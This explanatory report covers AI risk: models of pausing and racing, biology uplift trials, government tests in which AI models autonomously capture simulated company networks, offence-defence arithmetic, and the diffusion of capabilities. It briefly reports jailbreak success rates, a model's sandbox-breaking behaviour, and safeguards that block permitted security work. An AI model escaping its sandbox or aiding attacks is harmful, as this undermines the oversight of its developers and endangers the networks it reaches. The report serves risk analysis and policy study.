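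Gan calculates the value of delay in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Early on, delay is clearly worthwhile because a month of safety research removes about 8.3 per cent of that hazard, or a little over 0.11, while the extra month adds only 0.002. The value of delay falls to zero at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and there is much less hazard left to prevent. After that, a pause with safety research at its usual level raises the total risk.

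If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually raises the chance of catastrophe. Limiting the computing power for capability research so that the 18 months become 30 would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. A complete 12-month pause at the start, however, would lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. If step hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, the rush after the pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

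When safety research works, the best time to pause depends on whether its results stay useful for later models. If they do, the best time is immediately. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, a 12-month pause works best when it starts at month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause, so pausing too early adds only 3 percentage points of risk.

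The AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't be evidence that a pause would nearly halve the risk. In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces it. The model is more useful for showing what a pause such as those in AI training in 2026 has to achieve. Developers have to learn something that still applies to stronger models, and learn it before the current model is itself very dangerous.

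Gan therefore disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Trammell mostly about where safety comes from. In Gan's scenario, it comes from months of research, so faster development leaves less time for that research before each new level of capability. For Aschenbrenner and Trammell, growth itself brings protective technology and the wealth to pay for it. Each view can be true of different dangers. Growth might well help a society afford better defences against pandemics, while a developer that wants to understand its own AI models may need more time.

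### Competition and shared harm

So far we have assumed that one planner chooses the pace for everyone. A company that shares the harm with others has reason to take more risk than they would jointly accept. Imagine three companies, each worth $100 billion. One could earn an extra $2 billion by working faster, but this would add a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three. Its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it goes ahead. The other two have a combined expected loss of $2 billion, which leaves the group $1 billion worse off. The group loses even more if some of the extra $2 billion comes from customers the company took from its rivals. None of the companies has counted the public's losses, which could be far larger.

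Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds this problem to the same 18-month scenario. Three AI companies (labs) compete for a commercial prize, and a lab improves its chance of winning by arriving earlier. The lengths in months are from the paper or calculated with its formula.

| What the labs take into account | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
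|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only their own losses | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the losses their own research causes the labs | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Only their own losses, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs, set to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race is this fast only because of the prize and the shared harm together. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025. For a racing lab, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083, about 33 times as much.

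Gan assumed the strength of the race, however, by setting the pull of the prize so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, as in the scenario. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that split, not whether it is that strong. When Gan starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. The common rule also counts only the labs' own losses, so it may allow more risk than the public would choose.

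One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Countries face a similar problem. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, some rules reduce the leading country's risk but raise the world's, because the leader slows down late in the period and lets a less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

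### How safety gains get spent

Competition also reduces the benefit of safety research. If safety research in the racing scenario became 25 per cent more productive and the labs changed nothing else, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But moving a month faster would then add less danger, so the labs would race harder. They would raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

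People respond to safer equipment in a similar way. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory car safety features by driving more dangerously. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect, so the features still saved lives. Lyman has the same kind of worry about small reactors, because their makers want to use the extra safety to justify weaker containments and smaller emergency zones.

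A safety improvement can increase total harm if it leads someone to go ahead with a project they would otherwise have abandoned. Suppose a company refuses to release an AI model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, but would accept 2 per cent. If its engineers reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the company releases the model, and the public's risk rises from zero to 2 per cent. The public is better off only if the model's benefits outweigh that risk.

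## How does the risk of misuse change as AI models improve?

An AI model can be very good at a dangerous task and still add little danger, because the people who would misuse it may already be able to do the task, or may fail at another part of it. The risk of misuse depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. Developers can measure capability by testing the model alone, but to measure uplift they have to compare how people perform with and without it.

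Total harm also depends on how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 20 expert teams each attempt an attack, and that AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and each expert team's from 10 to 15 per cent. Each group then carries out one more successful attack on average, so the added harm is the same even though AI doubled the novices' chance and raised the experts' by only half.

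### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked with a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and how to use AI models, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

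Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person doesn't show whether AI helped or hindered them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

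In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

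The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may have known too little to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a much larger effect on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible because a novice with a sound plan can still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

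Neither result shows what the models of late 2026 add. The best models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks. Newer models might correct the errors that held novices back, or the novices might still fail at the manual work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But they could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, a limit a determined person would not have. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

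### Expert teams

For newer models, most of the public evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, says a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

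Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The older version referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer one, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best specialist.

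In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and decided that it had not reached CB-2, though the company found the second decision much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the test results in his blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams had 16 hours to write a research plan with the model's help on a harmless subject, such as viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model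 exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The estimate of 15 days is much weaker evidence of uplift than a trial, because graders guessed what the teams would have done without AI. It does suggest that a model with poor judgement saves experts a good deal of time, since they can discard its bad ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, also points out that Anthropic relies on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

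Some of the people who might misuse AI models already have scientific training. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is the company's account of how they used its models, and it doesn't prove that anyone was building a weapon.

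### From single tasks to whole cyberattacks

A biological attack still requires someone to do laboratory work. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model with network access can do nearly all of it, and a novice may need to supply little more than the target. A model's capability is therefore a better guide to how much it would help with a cyberattack than with a biological attack.

AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability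 advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because the test had become too easy. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Capturing one of its simulated company networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and captured the network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview in six. Between Opus 4.6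 and the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by less than half, but complete attacks went from none to three in ten. When every step of a long task must succeed, a modest improvement at each step can sharply raise the chance of finishing.

That network had no defenders or security tools, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the target in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

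AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could probably do better with larger budgets or human help, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable view of the models' technical skill, but the test made an attack easier than it would be on many real networks. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users or cloud services. However, many real networks are less secure. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyberattacks, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their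 own.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model with Critical cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. When experts tested Astra, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

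Outside testing supports a large increase in capability but also shows a limit. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult group. GPT-6.2 Astra did not solve any of those either, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). "Critical" therefore does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

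Of the four measures of risk, these tests mainly address the worst case, which has probably become more severe. They don't show how often people will attack or how much damage they will do, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all recently faced AI-assisted attacks. That shows attackers are using AI, but not whether the attacks would have failed without it. Harm per unit of benefit is even harder to estimate, because defenders also need the ability to find flaws in order to repair them.

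### Attackers first, defenders later

The offence-defence balance compares how easily attackers can do harm with how much effort defenders need to prevent it. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their answer for cyberattacks: further investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

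A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equally good tools. Each finds any given flaw with probability q, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. The attacker can use only the flaws that they found and the defender missed:

usable flaws = 100 × q × (1 − q)

With poor tools (q = 0.1), the attacker finds 10 flaws, but the defender has repaired one of them, leaving 9. At q = 0.5, the attacker finds 50, of which the defender has repaired 25, leaving 25. At q = 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has repaired 81, again leaving 9. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

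If an attacker needs only one flaw, a fall from 25 to 9 gives almost no protection. Even at q = 0.99, when about one usable flaw remains on average, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains. But attackers often need several flaws in succession, so repairing any one of them can stop an attack.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they may find mostly the same flaws, and a defender who runs it first could leave the attacker with very few to exploit. An attacker with a different model has a better chance of finding flaws the defender missed. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

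The number of flaws isn't really fixed either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent much of 2026 repairing flaws found with successive Claude models. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, said that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs", as would be expected if defenders were using up the supply. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's rate of discovery. A better model can find flaws that neither side could see before, which moves both sides back towards the part of the curve that favours attackers.

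### When repairs come late

The defender gains in this calculation only by repairing flaws before the attacker uses them. Suppose the defender repairs only a share p of the flaws they find in time. The attacker then keeps 100 × q × (1 − pq):

| Flaws each side finds | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | Half repaired in time | None repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10 |
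| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 90 |

If the defender repairs 80 per cent in time, the attacker's total still peaks and then falls, but by much less. If the defender repairs half or fewer, the total never falls, and every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence, and this is one way to read that condition.

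Many organisations are slow to install security fixes, and some run old equipment that can't be fixed. Announcing a flaw so that people can fix it also alerts attackers to it, and models have become good at using this information. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI built a newer test because it feared that the model had seen some of the answers in training. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't fix or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

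### Why biology may not recover

Software gives defenders unusual advantages. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of one can change the code. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) contrasts this with military defences such as minefields, whose owners have little to learn from outsiders and a lot to lose by revealing where the mines are.

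Defending people against a new virus takes time. Once researchers understand the virus, they still have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. For at least the first months of a new biological threat, better tools on both sides therefore mostly increase what attackers could do, which is closer to the table's last column. Understanding the threat may not even lead to a defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an advanced model that predicts the structure of proteins but can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. It also notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

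The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology already favours the attacker and that AI may increase this advantage. This is uncertain because defenders can prepare measures in advance that work without knowing the exact threat, such as masks, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Attackers also still face the practical difficulties that stopped most of Hong's participants. Biological misuse may therefore become easier more slowly than cyberattacks, but there may also be less reason to expect further progress to reverse the trend.

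### A head start for defenders

If better tools help attackers before they help defenders, developers can try to give the tools to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Its accompanying programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let large technology companies repair flaws before others could find them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved its advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and planned to give other defenders access later.

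In the 100-flaw example, giving the defender a new model first avoids a dangerous period in which the attacker can use many more flaws. Suppose that each side's old tools find 30 per cent of the flaws. The defender has repaired 30, and the attacker can use 30 per cent of the remaining 70, which is 21. A new model finds 80 per cent. If everyone receives it on the same day, the attacker can use 56 of the 70 until the defender has used the model and finished the repairs, when the number falls to 16. If the defender has the model first and finishes the repairs before the attacker gets it, the number falls from 21 to 6, then rises to 16 once the attacker has the model too.

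Defenders have made some use of this time. In November 2026 OpenAI gave selected customers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. It also reports that OpenAI had spent $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, on a search that produced repairs for 948 potential flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. In Britain, two government pilot schemes used AI to help find and repair more than 1,000 flaws in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These figures don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, and some of the flaws might never have been useful to an attacker.

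Restricted access also relies on safeguards that can fail. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Refusals alone would therefore not stop a persistent attacker, but OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts, which should lower the attacker's real odds.

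Stricter safeguards hinder defenders as well as attackers. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Some security researchers complain that such limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic has tried to make its limits more precise. It says that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than its predecessor but has equally robust safeguards.

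The lead that restricted access gives defenders may also be short. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best restricted ones, and expects open models with cyber capabilities like Astra's during 2027. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital or small firm outside the restricted programmes has to wait for those fixes and then install them, and may have no one whose job is to do that.

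## What happens to risk when AI capability becomes cheap and widespread?

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer decide who uses it. Peter Haigh expects such a model to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Many more people will then have these capabilities, which can raise the risk even if the world's most capable AI system has not improved.

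### The many-holders formula

Suppose that everyone who holds a dangerous capability has the same small chance, p, of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one holder does not is 1 − p. If N holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these results:

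| Holders | Chance of catastrophic use in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

The danger from each holder is the same in every row. The overall risk at first rises almost in proportion to the number of holders, and it flattens only because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

A more capable technology raises the risk further, because more attempts succeed and each success does more harm. If a better AI model doubles the chance of success and triples the damage while the number of holders grows tenfold, the expected harm rises sixtyfold.

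The formula assumes that holders act independently, but people who share an ideology or a grievance may act in the same years. Suppose the average p is still 1 in 100,000, but it is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 in 10,000 in the tenth. With 10,000 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent in the bad year. That averages 6.3 per cent a year, compared with 9.5 per cent when p is the same every year. The expected number of attacks is the same, so catastrophic years are rarer but have more attacks on average.

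The assumption that p is the same for everyone matters more. Developers vet most of the first users of a restricted AI model, but not the later users of an open one. If one of the 10,000 holders has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total risk nearly doubles, to 19 per cent. But if most newcomers are harmless and the average p falls to 1 in a million, the total risk from 10,000 holders is only 1 per cent.

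The formula also leaves out defence. If defenders stop 90 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk from 10,000 holders falls from 9.5 to about 1 per cent. To reduce it to the risk from ten holders, they would have to stop 99.9 per cent. That would be hard, but a single defence can work against many holders. Repairing a flaw in a program, for example, protects it against everyone who would have used that flaw.

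### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument about widely available dangerous capabilities. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would try to work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

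The energy in a nuclear bomb is cheap, but the fissile material is hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000. The difficulty of making the material, which nobody chose, has protected the world.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society changes in basic ways. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that states today can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, that the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and that people's motives vary widely. A few people,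 whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly.

How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and the other a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release. Most cities would survive if two groups a year succeeded with the bomb, but even one success with the biological agent might destroy civilisation. By the same reasoning, the spread of AI hacking tools would mainly make harm more frequent, as long as each attack damaged only one network. The spread of a tool that could help someone cause a pandemic would also make the worst case more likely.

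Bostrom thinks a general defence against such technologies would require constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. That would reduce N in the formula. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

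The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger has been growing. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people say small groups can do more and more damage, but that he has yet to see anyone show this trend in data. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, makes this kind of claim when it says that one person could harm about 5 people with a rock in the Stone Age, about 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and about 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945.

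That last figure is misleading because no individual could have built the weapon. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Hanson quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared the theoretical killing power of weapons through history. This power rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon have about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

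The lack of a trend is good evidence against the view that the world has steadily become more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because that concerns a threshold nobody has yet crossed. AI could also change this pattern by doing some of the support team's work.

Hanson also objects to the remedy. He thinks extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because it is very hard to weigh those that call for more government against those that call for less. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and global governance could have serious downsides, but says almost nothing about them. One downside is that total surveillance would itself be a dangerous capability, held by a single world government.

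Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, takes the hypothesis seriously but criticises two of its assumptions. The first is Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn that may contain a black one. Ćirković argues that technologies build on one another, so experts could map where research is heading and identify some of the dangerous branches in advance. The second is that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise people, so surveillance could increase p if it made a society more repressive. His main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But p clearly depends on how societies treat people, and the formula leaves this out.

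Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if society stays as it is. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and describes how people could be wrong about where they are on it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would have good reason to think their world was friendly until their chemists understood how magnesium burns, after which anyone could start a fire that spread across the planet.

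### Sotos's model of civilisations

Sotos (2017) turned the many-holders idea into a model of how long civilisations last. John Sotos, a physician, was concerned that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of people a power that only a few had held before. His model has two main quantities: the number of people able to end civilisation (E) and the yearly chance that each of them does (P). The chance that a civilisation survives for y years is

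(1 − P)^(E × y)

A civilisation lasts about 1/(E × P) years on average, where E is the number of people able to destroy it and P is each person's yearly chance of doing so. The median is 0.69 times that. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, the median is about seven years. If a million people have that power, a median survival of 1,000 years would require each person's yearly chance to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion.

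Sotos based his estimate of E on the number of scientists publishing in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He found that human civilisation's median survival time would be decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about P. The journal version, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), also applies the model to other planets. Half of the remaining civilisations die out in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10^24 would be left. Sotos offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe.

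The estimate for Earth depends on numbers that nobody has measured. A scientist who publishes on genetics may not be able to make a weapon that would end civilisation, so E may be much smaller than a count of authors suggests. P is a guess. The model treats defence as reducing E, because people whose weapons no longer work can't end civilisation. But if defences improve quickly, a survival time calculated with a fixed E will be too short.

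The result for other planets depends even more on the assumption that the risk stays constant. If one civilisation in 1,000 found a permanent defence in time, about one in 1,000 would survive indefinitely, or 1,000 out of a million, rather than one in 10^24. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) cites Sotos but treats the chance of self-destruction as an unknown. It describes holding that chance constant over time as a simplification, and notes that a chance of zero can't be ruled out.

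*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that societies become more cooperative as their technology advances, so a danger they could reduce is a poor explanation for why we see no alien societies. Its examples are nuclear war and carbon dioxide pollution, where the people who cause the danger also have reasons to prevent it. The argument is less convincing for Sotos's case, because a very cooperative society could still contain one person in a million who wants to destroy it.

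### How AI capabilities spread

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why AI capabilities spread even as the leading companies stay ahead. Over time, chips deliver more computing per dollar, and better algorithms need less computing to train a model of the same quality. This produces an "access effect", where more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", where anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

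Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $1 billion today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. That model will cost about $37 million to train after three years and $4 million after five. A company that still spends $1 billion then will get 243 times as much effective computing as it does now. Its models will probably have new abilities by that point, some of them dangerous, and those will spread in the same way.

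Training costs have fallen quickly in the past. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3 required, according to a count cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

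Most people will never train a large model, so the cost of using one matters more to them. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price per token of models that reach a given test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

The price of completing a task can fall much more slowly than the price per token, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, but the new model uses 60,000 tokens for a task that took the old one 10,000. The price per token falls by 90 per cent, but the price of the task falls by only 40 per cent, from 10 cents to 6. An attacker pays for the whole task, including failed attempts, so the fall in the price per token exaggerates how quickly attacks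 are getting cheaper. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra typically captured the Zero Energy network for $168, and at that price an attacker's main obstacle is getting access to such a model without its safeguards.

Open-weight models remove that obstacle after a delay. Epoch estimates that they trail the best models by about four months in general, and AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months and open-weight models follow the same path four to seven months later, then at any given time open-weight models can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long as the best models can.

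These lags don't show exactly when a capability becomes widespread. Developers may train an open model to do well on popular tests, and its scores would then understate how far behind it is on real tasks. Far fewer people can run the largest models than can download them, because the hardware is expensive. The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, others would have to wait for the access effect.

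A capability can also spread all at once if someone steals or leaks a model. Llama appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers who asked for it. Either way, the spread is irreversible, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Once thousands of people have copied a file, the company can't cut off their access as it could by closing a customer's account.

### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

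One response is to limit how many actors have access to dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips somewhat as they treat uranium, tracking the most advanced ones to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. It also calls on AI companies to protect their models from theft and detect customers who misuse them, and warns that open-weight models increase the danger.

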